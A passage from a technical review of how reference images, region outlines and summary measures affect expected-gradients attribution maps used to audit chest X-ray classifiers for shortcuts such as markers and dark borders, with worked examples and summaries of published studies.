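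| Disease-negative films | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Disease-positive films | (0.6, 0.05) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the black image, the map attributes the whole output to the lung and none to the border, which hides the shortcut. The border gets nothing because it is black in both images, so the factor x_i − x′_i is zero. The convergence checks would miss this, because the attributions sum to exactly 1.8 and more samples would give the same map. A plain gradient map would reveal the shortcut, since it leaves out that factor. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, split integrated gradients into the same two factors, the difference from the reference and the accumulated gradient. An auditor could display the accumulated gradient separately to look for pixels whose attribution is zero only because they match the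 reference.

When the reference is a white image, the lung's attribution is negative because the lung is darker than white. When the references are disease-negative films, the border accounts for 87% of the difference between the model's output for the film being explained and its average output for the references. Most disease-positive films also have dark borders, so using them as references leaves little difference to explain, and the map shows little of a shortcut that the references share.

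All four maps are correct. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) compares two maps of one forecasting network in the same way and concludes that "only the question differs". *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that people should choose the references to fit their question instead of treating them as a software detail.

*Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) reports that changing the reference greatly changed both the size and the spatial pattern of the attributions for a network that predicts global temperature from yearly temperature maps. But it suggests that a single uninformative reference should be enough for classification, because the classes already fix the decision boundary. The dark-border model is a counterexample. The black image has log odds of 0, which puts it exactly on the decision boundary, yet using it as the reference hides the shortcut.

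Morasso and colleagues also want the reference to lie on the decision boundary, but they recognise that different neutral references can give very different maps. Their algorithm, which they tested only on synthetic data, samples the boundary and picks one point on it as the reference for each input. In the dark-border model, the image (0.5, 0.3) is as neutral as the black one, and using it as the reference gives the lung an attribution of 0.3 and the border 1.5.

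### What it means for a pixel to be missing

The reference image is supposed to represent missingness, the absence of a pixel's information. The idea comes from game theory, where a player who has not joined a coalition is absent. A network cannot process an image with missing pixels, so the auditor has to fill them with some brightness, which may have a meaning of its own.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk from measurements such as blood sugar. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, but if the reference value is also zero, the difference between them is zero and blood sugar gets no importance.

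A single-colour reference hides that colour in the same way. The Inception network's map of a killer whale, made with a black reference, leaves out the whale's black parts. This is partly intended, since an absent feature should get an attribution of zero. But the method cannot distinguish a black pixel where nothing is present from a black pixel that is part of an object.

In medical images, the diseased area may be dark. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black reference image for photographs of skin cancer because melanomas are dark, so the map would give them no importance.

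Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) compared black and white reference images in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. They computed maps for 263 chest X-rays with a collapsed lung, where the escaped air looks dark, and 277 brain scans with tumours, most of which look bright. They then scored how well the highest-ranked pixels matched the region marked as diseased, with 1 as a perfect match. On the brain scans, the black reference scored 0.39 and the white one 0.21. On the chest X-rays, the white reference scored slightly higher, at 0.15 compared with 0.12 for black.

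### What each type of reference assumes

Using a black reference image means treating missing pixels as black, which hides dark areas and exaggerates bright ones. If a metal marker has a brightness of 1 and the tissue beside it has a brightness of 0.5, the marker gets twice the attribution for the same average gradient.

The maximum-distance reference makes each pixel black or white, whichever is further from its actual value. Every pixel then differs from the reference by at least half the brightness range, so none gets zero attribution just because it matches the reference. In the dark-border example this reference is (0, 1), which gives the lung 1.8 and the border 5.0. The border's value is two and a half times as large as with disease-negative films, because the border is compared with pure white instead of the usual border brightness. The Distill article also criticizes this reference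 for containing a lot of information about the original image, which means it doesn't represent missing information.

When the reference is a blurred copy of the radiograph, missing pixels are assumed to look like their surroundings. Blurring removes fine detail, so the map emphasises letters, wires and the outlines of ribs, and plays down smooth features such as a hazy shadow across the lower lung. The middle of a wide black frame stays black after blurring and gets an attribution of zero. The dark-border shortcut would therefore show up only as a strip where the frame meets the body.

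In uniform noise, every brightness is equally likely and every pixel is independent of its neighbours. If the reference is a single noise image, some pixels match the radiograph by chance and get no attribution, which leaves specks in the map. Averaging over many noise images removes the specks. In the dark-border example, the noise averages 0.5 in both pixels, so the lung gets 0.3 and the border 2.5.

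Adding Gaussian noise to the radiograph produces references in which a missing pixel has a value close to its actual one. The noise averages out for the lung pixel, so its attribution is zero. A black border pixel can only become brighter, because the Distill article keeps the noisy pixel values within the valid range. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the border pixel averages 0.08 in the references and gets an attribution of 0.4. This map describes the effect of small disturbances to the film and gives little information about the effect of a different border.

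Using references from the training data means assuming that a missing pixel could have had any value it has in other films. Each reference is a whole film, so its neighbouring pixels are consistent with each other. The map then emphasises what is unusual about the radiograph and hides what all the films share.

Averaging over many references does not fully prevent the method from missing important pixels. In a linear model, only the average brightness of the references at each pixel matters, so a pixel with that brightness gets a score of zero. In a real network, the gradient varies between blended images, so the positive and negative terms may not cancel, but their average may still misrepresent the pixel's importance.

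The mix of images in the reference set also matters, because the map for a mixed set is the weighted average of the maps for its parts. With nine disease-negative films for every positive one, the dark-border model's map assigns 0.27 to the lung and 1.83 to the border. With equal numbers, it assigns 0.15 and 1.13. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes the general point that the references are part of the definition of what the auditor is estimating. Two auditors with different reference sets will not converge on the same map however many samples they take. Replacing the reference set with a few cluster averages, a common way to save computation, also changes what is being estimated. For instance, an average of many chest films has no sharp marker.

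No type of reference image has been best in every test. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* ranked the pixels of 1,000 photographs by attribution, replaced the highest-ranked ones and measured how far the model's output fell. Training photographs and uniform noise did better than most other references. The blurred reference did equally well when the replacement pixels were also blurred, so the result depends partly on the replacement values.

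In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with four attribution methods on five tabular data sets, including spam emails and card fraud. Maximum-distance and uniform references often struggled to beat a random control. Constant, blurred and Gaussian references did well, as did those based on the training data. Haug and colleagues suspect that references work better the closer they are to the real distribution of the data, which would explain why uniform noise did badly on tables. It wouldn't explain why uniform noise did well on photographs, which don't look like noise either.

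### Padding, shoulders and missing markers

Software often adds black bars to a radiograph to make it square before shrinking it. If every reference has bars in the same place as the radiograph, the difference there is zero in every draw, so the bars get no attribution however strongly the model relies on them. If only the radiograph under audit has bars, the references have shoulders or arms there, and the map may show large attributions on plain black pixels. The same applies to the blank frame left by collimation.

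Attribution on an empty area of the radiograph can be correct. Suppose a marker lowers the log odds by 2, and half the references have a marker in a corner that is black in the radiograph. The empty corner gets −2 × (0 − 0.5) = 1, because the radiograph's log odds are higher without the marker. The same can happen at the top of the film if the references have a shoulder where the radiograph shows background. Laying the map over the average reference image as well as the radiograph helps, since the feature responsible may be visible only in the average reference image.

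The map will also be spread out if the radiograph differs from the references almost everywhere. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion, DeGrave and Lee (2020) trained a network on Stanford radiographs to distinguish AP from PA projections, which it did without error. Its expected gradients maps highlighted the laterality marker and the text, but also pixels all over the image, including the lungs. They concluded that such maps may not show whether a disease model ignores the projection. A change of projection alters the size and position of most structures in the chest, so a map that compares AP with PA radiographs cannot highlight just one place.

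An auditor who is checking for a shortcut other than projection can reduce this effect by using only references with the same projection as the radiograph. To study projection itself, they would use only references with the other projection.

The mix of hospitals in the reference set needs the same attention. In the two large collections that Zech and colleagues pooled, 73% of the films came from the NIH. With random references from that pool, an NIH film would be compared mostly with films from its own hospital, which tend to have the same kind of marker, while a Mount Sinai film would also be compared mostly with NIH films. The NIH film's marker would therefore tend to look less important, even if the model relied on the markers equally in both cases.

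Researchers can also choose reference images by disease label. DeGrave and colleagues used COVID-negative films as references when they audited COVID-19 detectors, so their maps show what distinguishes a film from the negative ones.

### Blended images lie outside the training data

Expected gradients evaluates the model on blends of the radiograph and a reference image. These blends are unlike any X-ray in the model's training data, so critics doubt that its gradients there reveal much about how it processes real X-rays. Geiger and colleagues raise this objection to references from the training set, which are realistic individually but show different anatomy from the radiograph. They add that the effect on attributions is poorly understood.

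*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) demonstrates the problem on a function of two variables with a bump at some distance from the input being explained. When the bump crosses the straight path from the reference to the input, the integrated gradients change substantially. If the bump touches neither end of the path, it changes how the total attribution is split between the variables but not the total itself. In a chest model, an odd response to blends of the reference and input images could therefore shift attribution from the lung to a marker without changing the output for any real film or the result of the completeness check.

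The Distill article points out that tests which replace pixels also show the model unnatural images, and that researchers still disagree about whether this is acceptable. Expected gradients therefore shares this problem with many other methods. Averaging over more references helps only if the errors on different paths are unrelated. They may not be, because every path between two chest X-rays passes through images that overlay one on the other.

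An auditor can compute the model's log odds for the blended images along some of the paths between a reference film and the film being explained. If a blend's log odds are well outside the range between those of the two real films, part of the map comes from behaviour that occurs only on blends. Log odds within that range are reassuring but don't prove that the gradients are sound.

### Generated healthy versions of the same film

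Geiger and colleagues try to keep the path realistic by generating a healthy version of each diseased image and using it as the reference. The model's output for the reference must show almost no evidence of the disease, and the reference must look like a plausible medical image and stay close to the original. One of their generators compresses the image into a short code and adjusts the code until the classifier labels the decoded image healthy with 99% confidence. The other adds noise to the image and removes it again with a diffusion model steered towards healthy images.

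They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the largest possible error of the map grows in proportion to the distance between the generated reference image and a perfect healthy version. They tested this by inserting tumour-like shapes into healthy brain scans, so that the original scan was the perfect healthy version. The maps became worse as the reference differed more from the original scan.

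The table compares the generated references with the standard ones on the chest X-rays. It gives the share of attribution that fell outside the marked region and a score for how well the attribution matched that region.

| References | Attribution outside the marked region | Match score |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 92% | 0.12 |
| White image | 90% | 0.15 |
| Blurred copy | 87% | 0.14 |
| Uniform noise | 94% | 0.07 |
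| 50 random training films | 92% | 0.12 |
| 50 healthy training films | 92% | 0.12 |
| Healthy version from the diffusion model | 85% | 0.15 |

Expected gradients with training films as references did no better than integrated gradients with a black image, and restricting the references to healthy films made no detectable difference at this precision. Even with the best references, 85% of the attribution fell outside the marked region.

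These scores measure how well a map matches the annotated disease, not how well it reveals shortcuts. If the classifier relied on a chest drain, a map that correctly highlighted the drain would count as wrong. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may use information outside the marked region.

A healthy version of the same film can be a bad reference for a shortcut audit. An ideal version would change the lung and leave the border unchanged. In the dark-border example it might be (0.5, 0), which gives the lung 0.3 and the border 0, so the shortcut is again missing from the map. Real generators also change other parts of the film. On the chest X-rays, the average change per pixel was only about twice as large inside the marked region as outside it. The generator that uses the classifier's feedback may also alter the shortcut, because this raises the classifier's score for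 a healthy film. The auditor would have to compare each generated film with its original to know what the map can show.

### Weighting the references

*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) keeps several references but gives more weight to those that produce better maps. For each reference, the method computes an integrated gradients map, uses the map to rank the pixels, and counts how many top-ranked pixels it must mask to halve the model's score. The reference's weight is inversely proportional to that count, so a reference that needs 1,000 masked pixels gets twice the weight of one that needs 2,000.

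They tested the method on photographs from two standard datasets, ImageNet and COCO, with seven networks. Each photograph had six reference images: one black, one white, one in the photograph's median colour, one in the average colour of its corners, and two of random noise. Compared with equal weights, the weighting improved the average score on a pixel-deletion test by 27% and the overlap with the main object by 12%. Computing a map took 3.45 seconds instead of 0.60.

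The deletion test resembles the rule that sets the weights, so the weighted maps were likely to do somewhat better on it. The overlap score is more independent of that rule, but it is higher for maps that highlight the object, so it is of little use for finding a shortcut in the background. Tran and colleagues call the equally weighted version expected gradients, but its references were these six artificial images, not training photographs. Their results therefore don't show that weighting would improve a map that uses real chest films as references.

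The weights also depend on how the masking is done. In the dark-border example with one black and one white reference, equal weights give the lung 0.3 and the border 2.5. If masking paints a pixel black, the black reference needs only one masked pixel, because it ranks the lung first and masking the lung lowers the log odds from 1.8 to 0. The white reference ranks the border first, but the border is already black, so both pixels must be masked to get the same drop. The black reference therefore gets two thirds of the weight, and the border's attribution falls to 1.67. If masking instead uses the average values from disease-negative films, the white reference gets two thirds and the border's attribution rises to 3.33. The method still requires choosing a neutral value, but for the mask instead of the reference. The reference in the corners' average colour is also risky for radiographs, because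 it is likely to hide the part of the image where markers and frames appear.

### Replacing the reference image with a prediction

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, start from a neutral prediction instead of a neutral image. This is the maximum-entropy prediction, which gives every class the same probability: 0.1% each for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and it would be 50% for a single yes-or-no finding. The algorithm changes the input in small steps so that the model's prediction moves towards the neutral one along the shortest path, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. It adds up the gradients along the way. Each image therefore gets its own end point, and the auditor doesn't have to pick a colour for a reference image.

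In the dark-border model, following the steepest route to log odds of 0 without FRInGe's smoothing ends at about (0.44, 0.26). The lung then gets 0.48 and the border 1.32, so this approach would reveal the shortcut, which does not show up with the black image even though that image is equally neutral. This is harder with a real network, because tiny, invisible changes may be enough to make its prediction neutral. Martino and Tschiatschek add penalties to keep the changes smooth, but the choice of penalties also affects the map.

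Martino and Tschiatschek compared the attribution method FRInGe with ten others, including expected gradients, on six ImageNet networks. FRInGe's clearest success was on a test of whether the size of the attributions matches the gain in confidence as pixels return to the image. It had the highest average score on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.597, compared with 0.577 for BlurIG, which follows a path of gradually sharper copies of the image, and 0.443 for ordinary integrated gradients. On the simpler tests that insert or delete pixels in order of importance, BlurIG was the best of the ten competitors and also beat FRInGe on ResNet-18. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that these tests may favour BlurIG because the tests blur the missing pixels.

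The algorithm does not always reach the neutral prediction. When it does not, completeness holds for the point it does reach, so an auditor should report how far that point is from neutral.

The papers on FRInGe and weighted integrated gradients include no tests on radiographs. Geiger and colleagues did use radiographs, but they scored the maps against marked areas of disease. None of the three papers tests whether its references help anyone find a known shortcut in a chest X-ray model.

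### Choosing and reporting the references

With no reference that suits every audit, the practical course is to make the comparison explicit and vary it:

1. State the contrast in one sentence, such as "Why does the model give this film higher log odds for pneumonia than pneumonia-negative AP films from the same hospital?" The sentence fixes the label, projection and hospital of the references.
2. Choose at least two reference sets that differ in one respect. Negative films from the same hospital and negative films from another hospital would make a useful pair for finding hospital shortcuts. Process all films in the same way, including the padding.
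3. Compare the brightness of the radiograph with that of the references, region by region. Where they are the same in every draw, the map will be blank whatever the model does, so mark those areas as untested.
4. Compute a map for each set, with enough samples that the differences between the maps are clearly larger than the sampling error.
5. Report the attribution of each region in log odds for both maps, together with the total difference that each map explains. Show where the maps disagree instead of averaging them.

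In the dark-border example, an auditor who used both references would report 0 for the border with the black image and 2.0 with the disease-negative films. The brightness check would show that the border gets 0 because it is black in both the radiograph and the black image. The 2.0 would be a reason to test the border directly by editing the film.

Agreement between two maps is weaker evidence if their reference sets lack the same kinds of images. For example, if all the films in both sets have the same black bars as the X-ray being explained, neither map will show anything at the bars, even if the model relies on them. An additional set without bars, or with bars of a different brightness, would let the auditor check whether it does.

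## Measuring how much of a map falls on the lungs and on the border

An expected gradients map explains the output for one radiograph, so a few striking maps can't show how a model treats a whole test set. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, point out that researchers may pick such examples to reach a particular result. They computed maps for every radiograph in their test set and combined them into one heatmap for each network, diagnosis and saliency method. For the networks trained on complete radiographs, these heatmaps often highlighted the upper left and right of the image, where burned-in text usually appears.

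Combining maps pixel by pixel works for text because text is in roughly the same place on most films. Lungs vary in size and position, so to compare the attribution on the lungs with that on the image border, the auditor has to outline the lungs on every film and add up the attribution inside each outline.

### Outlining the regions

Auditors usually get the outlines from a segmentation network, which labels the pixels that belong to each organ. Chapagai and colleagues used HybridGNet, which places landmarks around the lungs and heart. For the NIH films, they took ready-made HybridGNet outlines from CheXmask, a public collection that includes an estimated Dice score for each outline. The Dice score is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so identical outlines score 1. The researchers discarded outlines that had an estimated score below 0.7, which left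 98.8% of the films.

The team ran HybridGNet itself on the films from Stanford and Hanoi. It kept an outline if it contained the heart and both lungs, the lungs lay side by side, and the lungs covered between 10% and 70% of the image. Only one of 3,720 films failed. These checks catch gross failures, but an outline that leaves out the bottom of one lung would pass. The new outlines also matched those in CheXmask almost perfectly, with average lung Dice scores of at least 0.995. Since HybridGNet produced both sets, this agreement confirms that the team ran it correctly but is little evidence that the outlines fit the anatomy.

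The team then merged the organs into one thoracic region by taking the convex hull of the lungs and heart, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. They extended it downwards at the outer limits of the lungs, to 4% of the image height below the lowest lung pixel, because fluid collects in the recesses there. Finally, they widened the whole outline by 2.5% of the image size. The region contained, on average, 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal, depending on the hospital.

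This region is suitable for checking whether maps highlight the chest at all, but it is too coarse for a shortcut audit because it also contains the heart, the spine, many of the ribs and any chest drain or pacemaker lead that crosses it. A model that relies on the drain could score as well as one that relies on the collapsed lung.

An auditor looking for shortcuts would separate at least the lungs, the rest of the thorax, a band along the image border, and the markers. The shoulders, neck and upper abdomen can be grouped as a remaining region. The regions must not overlap, so the auditor needs a rule for pixels that fit two of them, such as those in a letter inside the border band or in a lung that reaches the band on a tightly framed film. Giving markers priority over lungs, and lungs priority over the border, would settle both cases. HybridGNet doesn't outline markers, so someone has to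 draw boxes around them or run a separate text detector.

*Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* (2026) splits the CheXmask lung masks into upper and lower zones. It also shrinks the lung mask and subtracts the smaller mask from the original, which leaves a thin band along the lung's surface, where a collapsed lung often shows.

Without a segmentation network, an auditor can still roughly separate the body from the dark background by treating the largest bright area as the body. But this would also count a metal letter as body if it touches the shoulder.

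### Anatomical enrichment

Chapagai and colleagues correct for area by dividing a region's share of the attribution by its share of the image. They call the result anatomical enrichment:

E = (attribution in R ÷ attribution in the whole image) / (area of R ÷ area of the whole image)

Here R is the region, and the attributions must be nonnegative. If the map is uniform, the region's share of the attribution equals its share of the area, so E is 1. If no attribution falls in the region, E is 0. If all the attribution does, E reaches its maximum, the area of the image divided by the area of the region.

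The correction matters for the border because the border covers much of the image. A band that takes up 10% of the width or height on each side leaves a central rectangle measuring 80% by 80%, or 64% of the image, so the band covers 36%. A uniform map would put 36% of its attribution there. If a third of a map's attribution falls on the border, the enrichment is 0.93, slightly below the 1.0 of a uniform map, so that share alone is not evidence of a shortcut.

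Suppose the thorax region covers 55% of the image and has an enrichment of 1.6, about the median that Chapagai and colleagues found for the positive findings of their convolutional network. The region then contains 1.6 × 0.55 = 88% of the attribution. The remaining 12% is spread over the other 45% of the image, which has an enrichment of 0.27. The maximum enrichment for the thorax region is 1/0.55, or 1.82.

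Small regions can have far higher enrichment. Suppose a marker covers 0.5% of the image and has 10% of the attribution, with the rest spread evenly. The marker's enrichment is 20. If the auditor measured only the border band, with the marker inside it, the band would have 42% of the attribution and an enrichment of 1.17, which few people would notice. This is the main reason to measure markers as a separate region.

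Chapagai and colleagues divide by area because hospitals frame the chest differently, so raw shares could differ even if the model behaved the same way. After this correction, a uniform map scores 1 at every hospital, but the maximum score still depends on the framing. At a hospital where the thorax fills 75% of the film, a map entirely inside the thorax would have an enrichment of only 1.33, below the 1.6 of the previous example. One remedy is to divide the average attribution per pixel inside the region by the average outside it. In the 55% example this ratio is 1.6/0.27, or about 6, and it has no upper limit.

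Black padding bars also distort the measure, because bars that all the reference images share get no attribution but still count as area. Bars that enlarge the image by 20% would reduce the thorax's share of the area from 55% to 46% and raise its enrichment from 1.6 to 1.92, although neither the model nor the chest has changed. The auditor should therefore exclude the bars when calculating the area.

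### Signed, absolute or positive attributions

Expected gradients gives each pixel a signed value, so the auditor must decide how to treat the negative ones. For example, the positive and negative attributions might total +2.0 and −1.2 log odds inside the thorax, and +0.6 and −0.1 in the rest of the image.

| Values counted | Thorax | Rest of the image | Share outside the thorax |
|---|---|---|---|
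| Signed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Absolute | 3.2 | 0.7 | 18% |
| Positive only | 2.0 | 0.6 | 23% |

The share outside the thorax varies by a factor of two, although all three rows describe the same map.

Only the signed sums keep completeness, so an auditor can read them in log odds. For example, a sum of 0.5 outside the thorax means that this area raised the output by 0.5 relative to the references. But positive and negative values cancel within a region, so a marker whose bright strokes add 1 and whose dark surround subtracts 1 would total zero. Signed shares can also be absurd. If the thorax totals −0.5 and the rest of the image +1.0, the rest has 200% of the attribution. Signed results are therefore better left in log odds than converted to percentages or enrichment.

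Taking absolute values counts evidence both for and against the disease without letting the two cancel. This suits an auditor who wants to know whether the model responds to a region at all, but it doesn't show whether the region counts for or against the disease.

Chapagai and colleagues kept only the positive values, which fits their question of where the evidence for a finding lies. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so this also made their methods easier to compare. Keeping only positive values would be the wrong choice for a model that relies on a marker to rule disease out, since that evidence is negative. The team gave maps with no positive values an enrichment of 1, the same as a uniform map, so an audit that follows this rule should report how many such maps there were.

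Sampling noise also inflates absolute and positive-only sums. Random errors in different pixels tend to cancel in a signed sum, but they add up when the auditor takes absolute values or drops the negative ones. If a pixel's true attribution is zero and its error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, it adds about 0.8s to the absolute sum on average and 0.4s to the positive sum. Over tens of thousands of pixels, these additions can be as large as the sum of the real attributions, and if the noise is spread evenly, it pulls the enrichment of every region towards 1. The auditor can check for this by recomputing the enrichment with four times as many samples, which should halve the noise.

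### Clipping and thresholds

Steps that make a map easier to look at can make it unreliable for measurement. Suppose a marker of 100 pixels has an attribution of 10 per pixel and the other 10,000 pixels have 0.1 each, so the marker has half of the total attribution. Capping the map at its 99th percentile, a common step before printing, reduces the marker's pixels to 0.1 each and its share to 1%.

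Other processing moves attribution across the outlines. Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, smoothed their Grad-CAM maps, clipped them at the 80th percentile, applied a gamma correction of 1.8 to change the contrast and widened the bright areas before measuring how much fell inside the lungs. They chose these settings on separate validation films and kept them fixed, so they could not tune them to the test results. The percentages still describe the processed maps and would change with different settings.

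Many studies turn the map into a yes-or-no mask of highlighted pixels and compare it with the lungs by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. In *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, Hathalia, Elegbede and Liu (2026) did this for 16 variants of layer-wise relevance propagation and the related deep Taylor decomposition. They rescaled each map to range from 0 to 1 and highlighted the pixels above a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7. They drew the lung outlines by hand. The table gives the average IoU for some of the variants.

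| Propagation rule | Pneumonia or normal, 0.5 | Pneumonia or normal, 0.7 | COVID-19 without pneumonia, 0.5 | COVID-19 without pneumonia, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha 2 Beta 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Z Plus | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Epsilon | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| W Square | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Flat | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Raising the threshold cut the score by half or more for W Square but barely changed it for Alpha 2 Beta 1. A comparison of two rules can therefore depend on the threshold, and Hathalia and colleagues recommend reporting scores at several thresholds.

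Even the high scores need careful interpretation. An IoU of 0.77 is possible only if the highlighted area covers at least 77% of the lungs. A map that perfectly highlighted a patch of pneumonia covering a tenth of the lung area would score 0.1. The highest scores came from COVID-19 films without radiographic signs of pneumonia, and Hathalia and colleagues warn against reading whole-lung overlap as accuracy in finding disease. The evidence is also limited, because the input films were only 64 by 64 pixels, the set of clinically described films had 13 images, and the team did not statistically test the differences between rules.

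Unlike enrichment, IoU has no fixed value for an uninformative map. The Flat rule spreads relevance evenly whatever the network has learned, so its enrichment should be close to 1 in every region. Its IoU was close to 0, probably because rescaling stretched small differences until only scattered pixels passed the threshold. Rescaling a signed map can instead highlight too many pixels. If the values run from −3 to 1, rescaling them to between 0 and 1 turns zero into 0.75, so every pixel without attribution counts as highlighted. A mask that covers the whole image has an IoU equal to the lungs' share of the image, and a study should report that share for comparison.

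The *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT* paper instead highlights the top 20% of pixels in each map, so one extreme pixel cannot determine how much of the image is highlighted. Because the highlighted area is fixed, the size of the lungs limits the highest possible IoU. If the lungs cover 30% of the image, a map whose top pixels all lie inside them has an IoU of only 0.67.

### Errors in the outline of a diseased lung

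Healthy lungs look dark on an X-ray and stand out against the surrounding tissue. Pneumonia and fluid turn parts of them white, so a segmentation network may leave those parts out of the lung mask. The error is then largest in the films that show disease, and it removes the part of the lung where a good model should have its attribution.

Suppose the lungs cover 30% of a film and have 60% of the attribution, an enrichment of 0.60/0.30, or 2. If the outline misses a white patch of lung that covers 5% of the film and has 20% of the attribution, the enrichment falls to 0.40/0.25, or 1.6. An auditor might conclude that the model relies less on the lungs in sick patients, when the drop comes from the outline's error. Discarding films with poor outlines doesn't solve this, because it may remove the sickest patients from the audit.

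People also disagree about where the lungs end. Teixeira and colleagues found that their segmentation network left out the area where the heart overlaps the lung, while one of their sets of reference outlines included it. An auditor has to choose one convention before comparing hospitals, since otherwise a change in how the lungs were outlined could look like a difference in what the model relies on.

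Haupt and colleagues reduced such errors by running two segmentation networks and keeping every pixel that either one labeled as lung. A physician on the team then checked all the test outlines. An auditor can also repeat the measurement with slightly wider and narrower outlines. If the result changes a lot, much of the attribution lies near the outline, and the auditor can't be confident which side it belongs to.

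### From single films to the test set

Averaging each region's number across films gives a result that is easy to misread. Haupt and colleagues measured the share of Grad-CAM attribution inside the lungs for a pneumonia network on 1,000 test films, split evenly between women and men and between films with and without pneumonia.

| Films | Share inside the lungs, men | Share inside the lungs, women |
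|---|---|---|
| All | 64.7% | 60.8% |
| Pneumonia, detected | 61.8% | 58.3% |
| Pneumonia, missed | 62.8% | 60.6% |
| No pneumonia, correctly called normal | 71.5% | 68.1% |
| No pneumonia, false alarm | 48.9% | 42.0% |

When the network raised a false alarm, less than half of the attribution fell inside the lungs, which the overall averages don't show. The 73 false alarms among women and 55 among men are too few to establish a difference between the sexes in this share (the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −1.6 to 15.3 percentage points).

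The gap between the sexes over all films is statistically clearer, but these shares are not adjusted for how much of the film the lungs cover. If women's lungs covered a smaller part of the film, even a uniform map would have less attribution inside them. Comparing rows within one sex reduces this problem. False alarms are most fairly compared with detected pneumonia, because both sets of maps explain a prediction of pneumonia, while the maps for films called normal explain a prediction of "normal". Among women, the share inside the lungs was 42.0% for false alarms and 58.3% for detected pneumonia. Haupt and colleagues treat such differences as a reason to investigate further, for instance by masking regions, not as proof of a shortcut.

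An average can also hide a rare marker. If a tenth of the films have one and the model relies on it heavily, the average for the border may barely rise. The auditor should report results separately for films with and without the marker, along with the spread across films. For confidence intervals, Haupt and colleagues and Chapagai and colleagues both resampled patients, since several films of one patient are not independent evidence. (The Hanoi films had no patient identifiers, so there Chapagai and colleagues resampled films.)

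*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes a way to summarise attributions over a test set without deciding in advance which regions matter. The method divides each image into regions, such as grid cells, and ranks them by average attribution. It then takes each region's median rank over the test set. Using ranks prevents a few films with very large attributions from dominating the summary, but it discards how much the regions' attributions differ.

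The method then compares the audited model's ranking with those of two other models. One is trained for the same task on data in which the suspected attribute, such as sex, is balanced across the labels. The other is trained to predict the attribute. If the audited model's ranking is more similar to the attribute model's than the balanced model's ranking is, the audited model may be using the same regions as the attribute model to recognise the attribute. The paper tests this on chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the label and sex as the attribute. An auditor could use the hospital as the attribute instead.

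### Why attribution inside the lungs may not be attribution to disease

A model can rely on a shortcut inside the lungs. Teixeira and colleagues trained networks to identify which collection a film came from, using either the whole film or only the segmented lungs. Removing the surroundings made the source harder to identify, lowering the F1 score from 0.93 to 0.78. But for the collection that supplied most of the normal films, the score on segmented lungs was still 0.91. A COVID-19 network could use the same cue to recognise normal films, and its attribution would then fall on the lungs. Dack and Dai's networks identified the source from the heart, lungs and vessels alone, which also suggests that shortcuts can lie inside the lungs.

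A public collection of children's radiographs suggests another cue that would also appear inside the lungs. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier using only file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. It predicted pneumonia with a balanced accuracy of 0.992 within the training collection, but 0.496 on the official test films, no better than guessing. Compression and resizing affect every part of an image, so a network that detected their traces could have a high lung enrichment. Vangala and colleagues did not show that their image networks detected these traces.

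A stable share of attribution inside the lungs doesn't guarantee reliable probabilities on new data either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mamun, Khansur and colleagues (2026) measured this share on data from an outside source. According to Chapagai and colleagues' summary, the share stayed largely stable, but calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, got worse.

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, distinguishes plausibility from fidelity, also called faithfulness. Plausibility is agreement with what a human expert would mark, and fidelity is agreement with what the model computes. Overlap with the lungs, or even with a radiologist's outline of the disease, measures plausibility rather than fidelity, so an auditor who chose the map with the highest lung enrichment could discard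 the one that showed the model relying on a marker.

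## Why looking at a map is not enough to judge it

Judging a map by eye has the same weakness as measuring its overlap with the lungs. A viewer calls a pneumonia map good when it highlights the lungs, because a radiologist would look for pneumonia there. But the model may rely on something else, such as a marker, and then an accurate map would highlight the marker and look wrong to the viewer. It is circular to accept maps because they fit the assumption that the model relies on disease, and then cite them as evidence for that assumption.

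In *Streamlit Application and Deep Learning Model for Brain Metastasis Monitoring*, a neuroradiologist, an oncologist and a neurosurgeon compared a model's maps with the signs of tumour growth and shrinkage that they would look for themselves. The maps matched those signs, and the paper cites this as support for the model's reliability. The match could come from a sound model, or from a mapping method that highlights any conspicuous lesion regardless of what the model relies on.

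Lago and colleagues describe a map that highlights patient information in the background of an image. The map would score badly on plausibility because it doesn't match an outline of the tumour, but it would be faithful if the classifier used that information to separate sick patients from healthy ones. They recommend evaluating plausibility and faithfulness independently, yet their framework tests plausibility first because an implausible map may offer little insight, however faithful it is. That order makes sense for their intended users, clinicians diagnosing a patient. In an audit for shortcuts, it could rule out the faithful map before anyone tests its faithfulness.

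### The altered digits

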